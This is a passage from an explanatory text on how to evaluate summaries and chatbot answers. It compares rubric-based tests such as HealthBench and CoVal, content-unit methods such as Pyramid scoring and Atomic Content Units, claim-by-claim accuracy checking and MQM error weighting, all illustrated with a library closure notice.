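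The number of meanings is uncertain, because the nine researchers who classified the papers for Howcroft and colleagues often disagreed about what a paper had measured. In their second trial, agreement on the criterion was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.25 among the five who agreed most. They revised their instructions again before the final count. They disagreed partly because the papers often left out the information needed to decide. For 311 of the 478 evaluations, the paper did not give the question raters answered.

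The taxonomy by Belz and colleagues has 111 standard criteria, each with a name, a definition and sample questions for raters. When a study's name for a criterion doesn't match its question, Belz and colleagues classify the study by the question, because that is what raters answered. One study reported results for "naturalness" but had asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. A sentence can meet that standard and still be unnatural in context, as "Is your bank account overdrawn?" would be in a set of cooking instructions.

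### Criteria for every prompt or for one prompt

Criteria can be general or specific to one prompt. A team can write general criteria, such as "Does the source support everything in the summary?", once and use them to compare answers to thousands of prompts, but raters must work out what each criterion means in each case. Raters have less to interpret when a criterion is written for a single prompt, such as "Does it say that reserved books are at Hill Street?" for a summary of one notice. But someone has to write a new set of these criteria for every prompt, so raters can't use them to score answers to a prompt that nobody has prepared for.

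A compromise is to write criteria for a type of task. For summaries of closure notices, one criterion might be whether the summary says when the service should resume. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, derived 29 reusable criteria from prompt-specific ones for health questions. For example, they combined criteria about not inventing laboratory results with others about preserving a patient's details, because both require an answer to be faithful to the evidence. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups. Two experts then checked 500 of the group assignments and found 95% correct.

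Not all 29 reusable criteria apply to every prompt, so Yang and colleagues use a language model to choose the relevant ones. Its choices matched the human-written rubrics 83% of the time. If the model chooses an irrelevant criterion, an answer can lose marks for lacking something nobody asked for.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language test of medical models, mixes shared and case-specific criteria, with a larger proportion of shared ones for simple cases. Its developers tried different numbers of criteria and found that too few missed the core of a case, while too many drew attention to minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32, and they settled on 30. A three-bullet summary of a library notice would need far fewer.

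### HealthBench: criteria from physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, relies mainly on criteria written for individual prompts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped OpenAI develop the test's 5,000 conversations and created the rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 3,474 prompts, which had 41,180 criteria in total. Each prompt had 2 to 48 criteria, with a median of 12. About 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. About 30% described things that an answer should avoid.

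Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Scoring follows the weighted formula in the first section, except that meeting a negative criterion lowers the score, and only positive points count towards the total available. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that people set these points without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another, so different prompts may follow different standards.

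The content of the criteria seems easier to defend than the points assigned to them. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of a related test, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 medical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the matching, and after manual checks the researchers allowed for an error rate of up to 3%.

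Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians range from 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) calculated agreement differently, from 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% could be due to chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who gave that answer at random at the same rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The data cover only 34 shared criteria, so agreement on the prompt-specific criteria, which make up most of HealthBench, could be higher or lower.

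Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medical knowledge and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Someone building a test can therefore reduce disagreement by improving the prompts as well as the criteria. But these differences in uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

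The wording of the criteria seemed to matter even less. The physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for value judgements than on factual ones, but differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case. A criterion may be easy to apply to one answer but hard to apply to another that half meets it. However, the study included only 34 criteria, so it is a weak test of how much improving the wording could help.

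### CoVal: criteria from the public

Experts can't settle whether a chatbot should take a side when someone asks if a universal basic income would help the US economy. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries to find out what members of the public want from such answers. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. The researchers acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote.

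Language models then removed unusable items. Some were not criteria, such as "I like this", and one was contradictory ("be neutral and take a position on one side"). The remaining 986 prompts and about 15,000 items make up the full version of the dataset. For the core version, language models merged items with the same meaning, then selected up to four per prompt that had the highest average ratings and were compatible with one another. People reviewed the results. About 95% of prompts have four core criteria.

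To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, rank new sets of answers to 140 of the prompts. Each set had three answers: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful and clear in general. The answer with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the scores matched its order for about 75% of pairs. Combining rankings evens out some of the differences between individuals, so the combined order is easier to predict than one person's choice.

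The core version did as well as the full one with about a quarter as many criteria. On the four original answers, however, the full version matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%, even though the same participants had seen those answers before writing criteria. The researchers caution that the two sets of answers are too different to compare directly. The later test may have been easier because a model had rewritten one of the three answers to meet the criteria.

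Many of the criteria in the full version conflict. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Participants gave positive average ratings to an item requiring the model to keep to the economic advantages and avoid moral or religious commentary. They also gave positive ratings to items requiring Islamic context and the effects on gender equality, so no answer can satisfy all of the items. The core version keeps gender equality but drops both the Islamic context and the instruction to keep to economics, so it doesn't serve people who wanted only an answer to the prompt's question.

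Selecting by average rating favours criteria that most participants support. If six people rate a criterion 10 and four rate it −10, its average is 2, and it ranks below one that all ten rate 3. A criterion that matters greatly to a small minority can also be excluded if everyone else mildly opposes it. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants, who may not represent people in general.

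Deciding which criteria are compatible also takes judgement. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would call that affirmation a moral opinion, but in the published example two versions of GPT-5 received credit for both criteria. Only one version met a third criterion, which requires the model to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't do this can delete the criterion and check whether that version still scores higher.

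## Measuring completeness

Many researchers measure completeness by asking raters whether a summary covers the important points. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), for example, raters score from 1 to 5 how well a summary captures the points that "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential". A summary that misses most of these points scores 1, and one that includes all the major points and key supporting details scores 5.

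Two careful raters could give Summary B of the library notice different scores on this scale. B omits the Hill Street branch, the reading hour and the cost. A rater who thinks the missing facts are minor might give it 5, while a rater with children might give it 3. Even raters who agree on which facts are essential might deduct different amounts for each omission. The scores alone don't show why the raters disagree.

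Splitting the content into units makes these decisions visible. A content unit is one small fact from a text that a rater can mark as present in a summary or missing from it. The eight numbered facts in the library notice are content units. Summary A has all of them except the inspection and scores 7/8, while Summary B has the first five and scores 5/8. Someone still has to choose the facts, but only once, and every rater then uses the same list.

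### The Pyramid method

People who write summaries disagree about what is important as much as people who rate them do. They choose different content from the same source, and the same person may choose differently on another day. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which uses this disagreement. Several people summarise the same source, and a fact counts for more if more of them included it.

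*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) illustrates its approach with six human-written summaries of articles about an industrial espionage case. All six included the fact that José Ignacio López left General Motors for Volkswagen, though one used the word "hiring" and another used "moved". An annotator compares the summaries, marks these passages as one unit, labels it in plain words and gives it a weight of 6. Three of the six dated the move to March 1993, so the date is a separate unit with a weight of 3. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so stacking them by weight forms a pyramid with the most widely shared facts at the top.

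Suppose three librarians each summarise the closure notice. All three include facts 1, 2, 3 and 5 (the closure, its start, the reopening date and the loans), two include facts 4 and 6 (the inspection and Hill Street), and one includes facts 7 and 8 (the reading hour and the cost). The weights add up to 18. Summary A lacks only the inspection and scores 16, while Summary B scores 14. Weighting narrows A's lead, which was 7/8 to 5/8 without weights, because most of the librarians also left out two of the three facts that B lacks.

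The pyramid score itself compares a summary with the best one possible:

$$P = \frac{D}{\text{Max}(X)}$$

D is the total weight of the units in the summary, and Max(X) is the highest total that any summary with X units could reach. In the original version, X is the number of units in the summary that the rater is scoring. In the modified version, X is the average number of units in the reference summaries, which is six for the three librarians. The two versions rank A and B differently:

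| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Share of total weight | 16/18 = 0.89 | 14/18 = 0.78 |
| Original pyramid score | 16/18 = 0.89 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Modified pyramid score | 16/16 = 1.00 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

B gets a perfect original score because no five facts could have a higher total weight than the five it includes. A loses marks on the original score for including minor facts instead of the inspection, and for the invented roof, which counts as a unit but has no weight. The original score therefore measures how well a summary used its space. The modified score is closer to measuring completeness, because it compares the summary's content with that of a typical human summary. In a 2005 evaluation of 27 summaries for each of 20 sets of documents, Nenkova and colleagues found that the modified score separated systems better and was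 less affected by annotators' mistakes. It also took less work, since annotators could ignore content that wasn't in the pyramid.

The method usefully allows different summaries to be equally good. If a pyramid has two units in its top tier and four in the second, a summary with room for four units should include both from the top tier and any two from the second. Six combinations of units satisfy this, and all get full marks.

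However, the quality of the weights depends on the writers. Nenkova and colleagues assume that all writers of reference summaries are equally good at it. The weights also reflect the writers' interests, which may not match the readers'. If none of the three librarians had mentioned the reading hour, it would have had no weight, no matter how much parents wanted to know about it.

### How many reference summaries are enough

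To find out how much the choice of writers matters, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They scored pairs of summaries with pyramids built from one to eight of the others, and compared each result with the one from a nine-reference pyramid. They treated scores less than 0.06 apart as ties, because scores differed by about that much when two people annotated the same material.

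Comparisons of two summaries using a single reference gave the wrong result 35% of the time. When the summaries really differed, the worse one scored higher in 8% of cases. One summary's score could range from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose reference the researchers used. With four references, the error rate fell to 14% and the worse summary almost never scored higher. With five, the error rate was 10%. Nenkova and colleagues recommend using four or five references. The error rates for larger pyramids are probably too low, because a pyramid built from eight of the nine references is bound to resemble one built from all nine.

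Matching units to summaries is also hard for people without training. In the 2005 evaluation, volunteers under time pressure had to find which of 88 to 171 units appeared in each 250-word summary. Agreement within six pairs of volunteers ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores were more consistent than their individual decisions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.95 for the modified score. This can happen because two volunteers who find different units may still arrive at similar totals.

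### Atomic Content Units

Writing four or five references for every source is expensive. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the Pyramid method by using one reference per source, smaller units called Atomic Content Units, and no weights.

The researchers wrote all the units themselves. For each sentence of a reference summary, they wrote one unit for the main point, then one for each further fact, repeating just enough of the main point for the unit to make sense alone. For example, "Riverside Library closes for repairs from 3 March" would become "Riverside Library closes", "Riverside Library closes for repairs" and "Riverside Library closes from 3 March". The researchers proofread each other's units until they had a shared understanding of the task, then assigned one person to each reference. Each summary took two to five minutes, for a total of about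 150 hours.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then did the matching. They had to pass a test first. They saw the units, the reference and a machine's summary, and marked each unit as present or absent. The score of a summary s is the share of units that it contains,

$$f(s) = \frac{\text{matched units}}{\text{all units}}$$

One of the study's examples is about a football match. According to the reference, Chelsea didn't get a penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar, a Brazilian whom Didier Drogba replaced at half-time. A summary by BRIO, the system trained to imitate references, scored 0.77, while GPT-3's scored 0.33. GPT-3's summary described the collision and the lack of a penalty but left out Ospina's name, Oscar's nationality and the substitution. It also included television pundits' opinion that Chelsea should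 have had a penalty, which didn't raise its score because the reference didn't mention the pundits.

The finished collection has about 22,000 summary-level annotations of 28 systems, covering two sets of news articles and one set of conversations. Agreement on individual units, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, compared with averages of 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier collections.

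### Units compared with direct ratings

Liu and colleagues also asked workers from the same pool to rate summaries directly from 1 to 5. The raters judged summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems, answering a different question each time:

| What raters judged | What they saw besides the summary | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How good the summary seems | Nothing | 0.35 |
| How well it covers the article's key points | The article | 0.22 |
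| How similar its content is to the reference | The reference | 0.27 |
| Whether each unit is present | The reference and the units | 0.75 |

Direct ratings of coverage had the lowest agreement. Agreement rose only to 0.27 when raters compared a summary with the reference, even though the reference should have settled which content mattered. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking raters about one fact at a time.

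The researchers then averaged the scores for each system. Coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings by people who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. After an adjustment for length, their correlation with unit scores was −0.09. Someone who hasn't seen the article can't know what a summary leaves out, so the raters who had seen it may have been relying largely on a general impression. In a check on four raters, each rater's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with their own scores for summaries seen without the article, but at only 0.19 with other raters' coverage scores.

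These figures are less conclusive than they look, because they come from 12 systems, and for individual summaries the first two correlations fall to 0.53 and 0.55. Longer summaries often do cover more, and the extra detail might impress raters whether or not they have the article, although the instructions asked whether a summary had "all and only the important aspects". The adjustment for length also explains part of the gap between ratings and units, because the ratings track length closely and the adjustment deliberately removes its effect. The study shows convincingly that the two methods measure different things, but it's less clear which is closer to what readers want.

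The choice between unit scores and direct ratings also affects how well an automatic score appears to perform. ROUGE's simplest form, which counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.64 with the length-adjusted unit scores but −0.21 with direct ratings of coverage. ROUGE and the unit scores both depend on the same reference, so some of their agreement is expected.

### When the reference is poor

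In a further comparison of four systems, GPT-3 had the highest average rating for coverage, 3.76 out of 5, but the lowest unit score, 0.27. BRIO was rated 3.49 but had a unit score of 0.43. Raters who could see the article gave the human-written references the lowest average rating of all, 2.94. These results suggest an objection to the method, since a system that chooses better content than a poor reference gets a worse score.

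The objection is worth taking seriously because the news references were article "highlights", a kind of summary that OpenAI's researchers found can leave out key points.

Liu and colleagues reply that a summarising task should specify what the summary should contain, and that a reference is one way to do this. The unit score then measures whether a system included that content. They consider collecting better references a separate project, and say that researchers should use existing datasets only for tasks that the references suit. They also point out that raters preferred GPT-3's summaries and disliked the references even without seeing the articles, so the references' low ratings may partly reflect a preference for a certain kind of writing.

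That's a reasonable defence of the method for comparing systems on a fixed task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a summary serves its readers. If a librarian's reference leaves out the Hill Street branch, summaries that also leave it out can score 100%, and borrowers will still go to the wrong building. The library would need to check the reference against what borrowers need to know before using it to judge whether summaries serve them.

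### Adjusting for length

A summary could get a perfect unit score by copying the entire source. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that penalises summaries longer than the reference:

$$\tilde{f}(s) = f(s) \times \exp\left(\min\left(0, \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

Here |s| and |r| are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and α controls the length penalty. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score, because the exponent is 0 and exp(0) is 1. For longer summaries, the score falls with each extra word, and it falls faster when α is smaller.

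The adjustment can make a large difference. In the study, the GSum system wrote news summaries that averaged 78 words and included 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and included 36.4%. After adjustment, they scored 34.9 and 34.1, so almost all of GSum's advantage disappeared. A reader with time for 78 words might still prefer GSum's summaries for the extra facts.

For the library summaries, the 40-word limit can replace the reference's length. Summary A has 52 words, so 1 − 52/40 = −0.3. With α = 1, its score is 0.875 × exp(−0.3), or 0.65. Summary B has 29 words, so its score stays at 0.63. With α = 0.5, A's score falls to 0.48, well below B's.

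The winner therefore depends on α, and nothing about the library determines the right α. Liu and colleagues chose the values that came closest to removing the correlation between score and length, which were 2 and 5 for the two news collections and 0.5 for the conversations. This prevents systems from gaining by writing more, but it doesn't reflect how much any reader values an extra fact. They also recommend treating length as a separate quality, which keeps that trade-off visible.

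### How many articles a comparison needs

Even with consistent raters, a study can miss a real difference between two systems if it covers too few articles. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Liu and colleagues estimated power by repeatedly drawing random samples of articles from their data and counting how often a statistical test found a significant difference between two systems.

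They grouped pairs of systems by the gap between their ROUGE scores, measured as the share of the reference's words that each system's summaries contained. When the gap was one to two points, power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. With the 50 to 100 articles that studies typically use, power reached 80% only when the gap was more than five points. These estimates assume that every pair of systems really differs, and the ROUGE gap is only a rough guide to the size of the difference.

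Few researchers seem to plan for enough examples to detect a difference between models. Of 55 summarisation papers from 2022 that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 39 used human evaluation, and none of those 39 calculated its statistical power. About 93% of the human evaluations whose size the survey recorded covered 200 examples or fewer. If the library compared two similar models on 50 notices and found no significant difference, it would learn very little about whether one was better.

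Treating each unit as a separate observation, as Nenkova and colleagues suggest, might provide more information from a small sample. With 20 sources of 100 units each, this gives 2,000 observations per system instead of 20. They provide less information than 2,000 independent observations would, because a system that misunderstands one article may miss many of its units at once.

### What counts as one unit

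Summary A presents the expected reopening as definite. If a rater gives it no credit for fact 3 for that reason, its score falls from 16/18 to 13/18, and Summary B wins with 14/18. A single yes-or-no judgement can reverse the result, so raters need rules for near matches.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, gives an example of such rules. Raters compare facts from a machine's summary with minutes written by a person, and decide whether that person thought each fact worth recording. A fact counts if it is a more specific version of a point in the minutes, but not if it repeats something the rater has already matched. Raters who can't decide must choose the answer they would defend and write "borderline" next to it. Two raters working separately gave the same answer about 91% of the time. The library would need an extra rule for statements that drop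 a qualification such as "expected".

Smaller units also reduce the number of points lost to a near match. The library could split fact 3 into the reopening date and the fact that it is only expected, worth 1.5 points each. A would then score 14.5 out of 18, just ahead of B. But somebody has to decide where to split, and Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible.

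*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this problem by building units around verbs. For each verb in the reference, an annotator writes short questions about who did what, when and where, and answers them. Each question-and-answer pair is one unit. Suppose a reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine, and a summary says that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. With the older units, the summary gets no credit for "British firm developed the vaccine", whereas with *QAPyramid* it gets credit for what was developed but not for who developed it.

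Annotators wrote 8,652 such pairs for 500 news references, or about 17 per reference, compared with 11 Atomic Content Units. Two other people checked each pair and agreed 91% of the time. Raters then looked for the pairs in summaries by ten systems. Their agreement was 0.74, almost the same as for Atomic Content Units, although they had more decisions to make. In 21% of cases, a summary contained only some of the pairs for a verb, which a single yes-or-no unit would not have shown.

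Relying on grammar causes two problems. Some references had phrases without verbs, such as "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg", so the researchers had to write pairs for these by hand. A fact that involves several verbs can also earn credit more than once.

Zhang and colleagues also had to change the length adjustment, because some language models repeat themselves. Llama-3-8B's summaries averaged 273 tokens, while the references averaged 58. Its unadjusted score was 0.54, close to the study's best of 0.56. After penalties for repetition and length, it scored 0.40, the lowest of all.

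How much effort to put into writing the units depends on what the scores are for. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, compared human-written units with sentences taken from the reference. A language model checked which units or sentences each summary supported, and the researchers compared the results with human Pyramid scores. For ranking whole systems, sentences did almost as well as units, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 against 0.95 to 0.99. For individual summaries of long texts with four references, the correlations were 0.73 for sentences and 0.76 for units. But when the references were only about 20 words long, the correlations for individual summaries were 0.37 for sentences and 0.70 for units.

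The comparison favours the human-written units because people used those same units to produce the reference scores. Even so, the gap for short summaries is large. A library that only wants to choose between two models could probably check whole sentences on many notices. To find out whether a particular three-bullet summary is complete, it would do better to have people write units.

### Key facts taken from the source

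A team that doesn't trust its references, or has none, can take units directly from the source. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) did this for 225 texts of nine kinds, including news, medical papers and meetings. GPT-4 drafted a list of key facts for each text, and three other language models voted to remove some. Human raters then checked whether each remaining fact was important, correct and relevant, and kept 2,509 of 2,673. Completeness is the share of a text's key facts that a reader could infer from the summary.

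The raters agreed well when checking the facts, at 0.88 on a measure suited to tasks where most answers are the same. Agreement on whether a summary contained a fact averaged 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, ranging from 0.80 for how-to articles to 0.41 for medical papers. So using units doesn't guarantee the high agreement found with news, especially when the material is long and technical. During the checking, raters could also only reject facts the models had generated, not add ones the models had missed.

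On texts other than conversations, the nine summarising models in the study included an average of 67% of key facts from short texts and 32% from long ones. GPT-4, which did best on conversations and long texts, included 79% from short texts and 45% from long ones. Long texts had more key facts, about 14 in the draft lists compared with 8, so the summaries may have included a smaller share partly because they were not proportionally longer. Lee and colleagues had also picked texts on which at least one model seemed to invent something, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary texts.

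What counts as a key fact depends on the kind of text. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the drafting model a list of categories for each kind. They based most of the categories on types of information that recur in human-written summaries. For news, the categories include the main topic, background and official statements. For conversations about bookings, they include the customer's requests, prices and times. Two specialists in language technology compared the resulting key facts for 150 documents with those drafted by the UniSumEval method, and preferred the new ones 75% of the time.

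The raters in this second study agreed more about which facts a summary contained, at 0.79, but each rater saw a language model's answer, with its reason, before answering. When the researchers rechecked UniSumEval's accuracy labels, for which raters had also seen a model's verdict, they found that 95% of the wrong labels matched that verdict. Raters who copy the same suggestion will agree with each other whether or not it's right, so the 0.79 may be partly due to the model's help.

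The categories are still the same for all readers of one kind of text, even when those readers want different things. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a summary of a medical paper might need to focus on treatment for one purpose and on the spread of the disease for another. The reporter and the parent reading the library notice also need different information, so a list of categories for "public notices" wouldn't solve the problem.

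### Deciding which facts matter most

UniSumEval counts every key fact equally, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. The Atomic Content Unit score also counts its units equally. Instead of counting references, people can label each unit's importance. Raters do this at TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, for systems that search documents and write an answer. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) explains that a unit, called a "nugget" at TREC, is "vital" if it is essential and "okay" if it adds supplementary detail. A lenient score gives credit for both kinds, while a strict score counts only vital nuggets and usually requires the answer to support them fully.

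These labels depend on who assigns them. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared human assessors with language models on TREC's 2024 topics and found that people labelled fewer nuggets as vital. People also produced about 14 nuggets per topic, whether they wrote the lists themselves or edited a model's, compared with about 18 when a model worked alone. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that fully manual and fully automatic evaluation agreed least on the strict vital scores. A strict vital score leaves out minor facts, so each decision about what is vital affects it more.

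Some evaluations also require evidence for each fact. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a nugget counts towards a report's completeness only if the report states it correctly and supports it with a citation. Without such a requirement or a separate accuracy check, false statements do not lower most unit scores.

For the library summaries, only a few of the weights affect which summary scores higher. If A gets credit for the reopening date, both summaries contain facts 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the weights of those facts can't change the order. B then has a higher total weight than A only if the inspection matters more than Hill Street, the reading hour and the cost combined. Few borrowers would say it does, though it probably does for someone planning a long bus ride to the library on 14 April.

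## Measuring accuracy

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the source supports it. The detail "roof" in Summary A may well be true, but the library's notice doesn't support it. Conversely, if the notice misprints the street where borrowers collect reserved books as Hill Street instead of Mill Street, a summary that repeats the error matches the notice but is false.

Without instructions, raters may mix up these two questions. Someone who has seen scaffolding on the library's roof might accept Summary A's claim, while someone who hasn't would reject it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) settles most such cases by defining an error as a statement that contradicts the source or isn't "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. Under this definition, the claim about the roof is an error even if the rater has seen the scaffolding.

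The instructions should also cover sources that seem wrong. The library could ask raters to report a suspected misprint separately, without lowering the summary's score, so that the library can correct the notice.

Many open-ended answers aren't based on a source document. When a chatbot answers a health question without one, raters have to judge whether each claim is true, so they need to know which references they may consult and which to trust if two disagree. This fact-checking usually takes longer than comparing a summary with one document.

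### Checking one claim at a time

To check a summary, a rater can split it into claims and look for the passage in the source that bears on each one. The rater then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. Summary A makes eight claims:

| Claim in Summary A | What the notice says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library will close for repairs | The same | Supported |
| The repairs are to the roof | Nothing about which part | Absent |
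| The closure starts on 3 March | The same | Supported |
| The library will reopen on 14 April | It is expected to, subject to inspection | Supported, if the rater is lenient |
| Loans due during the closure are extended to 21 April | The same | Supported |
| Reserved books are at Hill Street | The same | Supported |
| The reading hour is cancelled while the building is shut | The reading hour is cancelled | Supported, by inference |
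| The repairs will cost £240,000 | The same | Supported |

The accuracy score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

Accuracy is the share of a summary's claims that are supported. Seven of Summary A's eight claims are supported, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. All five of Summary B's claims are supported, so it scores 1. Summary A's completeness score is also 7/8, but only by coincidence, because completeness is the share of the notice's facts that the summary includes.

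Because accuracy is the share of claims that are correct, a summary can raise its score without correcting anything. Summary A could reach 9/10 by adding two harmless claims from the notice and keeping its error about the roof, so the number of errors is worth reporting too. A summary can also be perfectly accurate but useless, such as "Riverside Library will close."

The formula treats contradicted and absent claims alike, but recording them separately helps developers find out what is going wrong. In UniSumEval, the collection of summaries described in the previous section, Lee and colleagues had raters sort errors into four types. Out-of-article errors add something the source lacks, as "roof" does. The other three distort the source by getting a person or thing, a relationship, or a whole sentence wrong. Out-of-article errors made up a larger share of the errors by commercial models of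 the time, such as GPT-4-turbo, than of those by older, smaller systems.

The size of a claim also affects the score. UniSumEval's raters judged whole sentences, so a single error made the sentence wrong. One of Summary A's four sentences mentions the roof, so the summary would score 3/4. Krishna and colleagues found that sentences in long summaries held too much information to judge at once, so they split them at conjunctions and punctuation marks.

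### Claims that are hard to judge

Summary A's claim about the reopening date drops "expected" and "subject to inspection". If a strict rater rejects the claim, A's score falls from 0.875 to 0.75. A rule such as "reject any claim that is more certain than the source" would make raters consistent.

The notice says only that the reading hour is cancelled, and A adds "while the building is shut". Most people would infer this from the notice, and the definition in *LongEval* allows claims that the source heavily implies. The claim "The reading hour will resume on 14 April" goes further. It may well be true, but the notice doesn't say whether or when the reading hour will return. Raters are more likely to agree on which inferences to accept if their instructions include examples of both acceptable and unacceptable ones.

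Raters can easily miss an error that mixes people up, because all the right names are there. In the football match from the previous section, Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. A rater checking the claim that Oscar replaced Drogba will find both names and a substitution in the right passage, and may not notice that the claim reverses the players' roles. Pronouns make such mistakes harder to spot. One rater in *LongEval* reported that summaries often confused similar things from different parts of the source, especially when pronouns were involved. Whoever splits a summary into claims should therefore replace each "he" or "it" with the name a reader would assume.

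Claim-by-claim checking can also miss a misleading combination of true statements. Suppose a summary says, "The repairs will cost £240,000. The children's reading hour is cancelled." The notice supports both sentences, but a parent might conclude that the library has cut the reading hour to pay for the repairs. Raters can catch this by writing down what a summary seems to say before they read the source, as OpenAI's raters did in 2020, and then checking those notes against the source too.

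### Giving serious errors more weight

If Summary A left out the word "roof" but gave the wrong closing date, it would make seven claims and score 6/7, or 0.857. That is almost the same as its actual score of 0.875, although a wrong date could send people to a locked building and the word "roof" will mislead hardly anyone. OpenAI's 2020 scale roughly accounted for how serious an error was by taking off more for a substantial unsupported claim than for a small one.

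Researchers in machine translation have a more detailed system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. Raters highlight each error in a translation, then give it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM for comparing translation systems. The main categories in this version are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. Accuracy covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and text left untranslated. Raters can also record errors in the source text, which don't count against the translation.

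A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. Raters can mark a matter of taste as neutral, which costs nothing. The points are:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled for raters to identify separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
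| Any other minor error | 1 |

Suppose the German version of the notice says "Die Bibliothek öffnet voraussichtlich am 14. April wieder" (the library is expected to reopen on 14 April). A system translates this as "The libary will reopen on 24 April", without a full stop. The wrong date is a major mistranslation and adds 5 penalty points. Leaving out "expected" is an omission, and adds another 5 if the rater considers it major. The misspelling of "library" adds 1 and the missing full stop 0.1, for a total of 11.1. If the rater considers the omission minor, the total is 7.1, so a rater's decision about severity can affect the score more than all the spelling and punctuation errors combined.

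Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 points for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between telling systems apart and producing the same ranking when they resampled the data. The general MQM guidelines recommend a steeper scale of 1, 10 and 100 points, with 100 for "critical" errors. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the translation. Someone evaluating summaries of medical records might want to put it back for errors such as a wrong dose.

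MQM needs some changes before it can be used for summaries. Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave things out, so most omissions belong under completeness. An omission is an accuracy error only if it changes the meaning of what remains, as dropping "expected" does. With that change, Summary A might get 1 penalty point for the roof and 5 for the reopening date, while B gets none. For a reporter about to print the claim about the roof, that error could be major too.

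### What error marking changed

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on translations from the 2020 evaluation run by WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. For each of two language pairs, professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations, some produced by humans and the rest by machines. Three of these professionals judged each passage, which they saw in the context of its document.

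The MQM rankings differed substantially from WMT's own. One English-to-German translation, which linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could, rose from last place in WMT's ratings to third under MQM. Every human translation ranked above every machine translation under MQM. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

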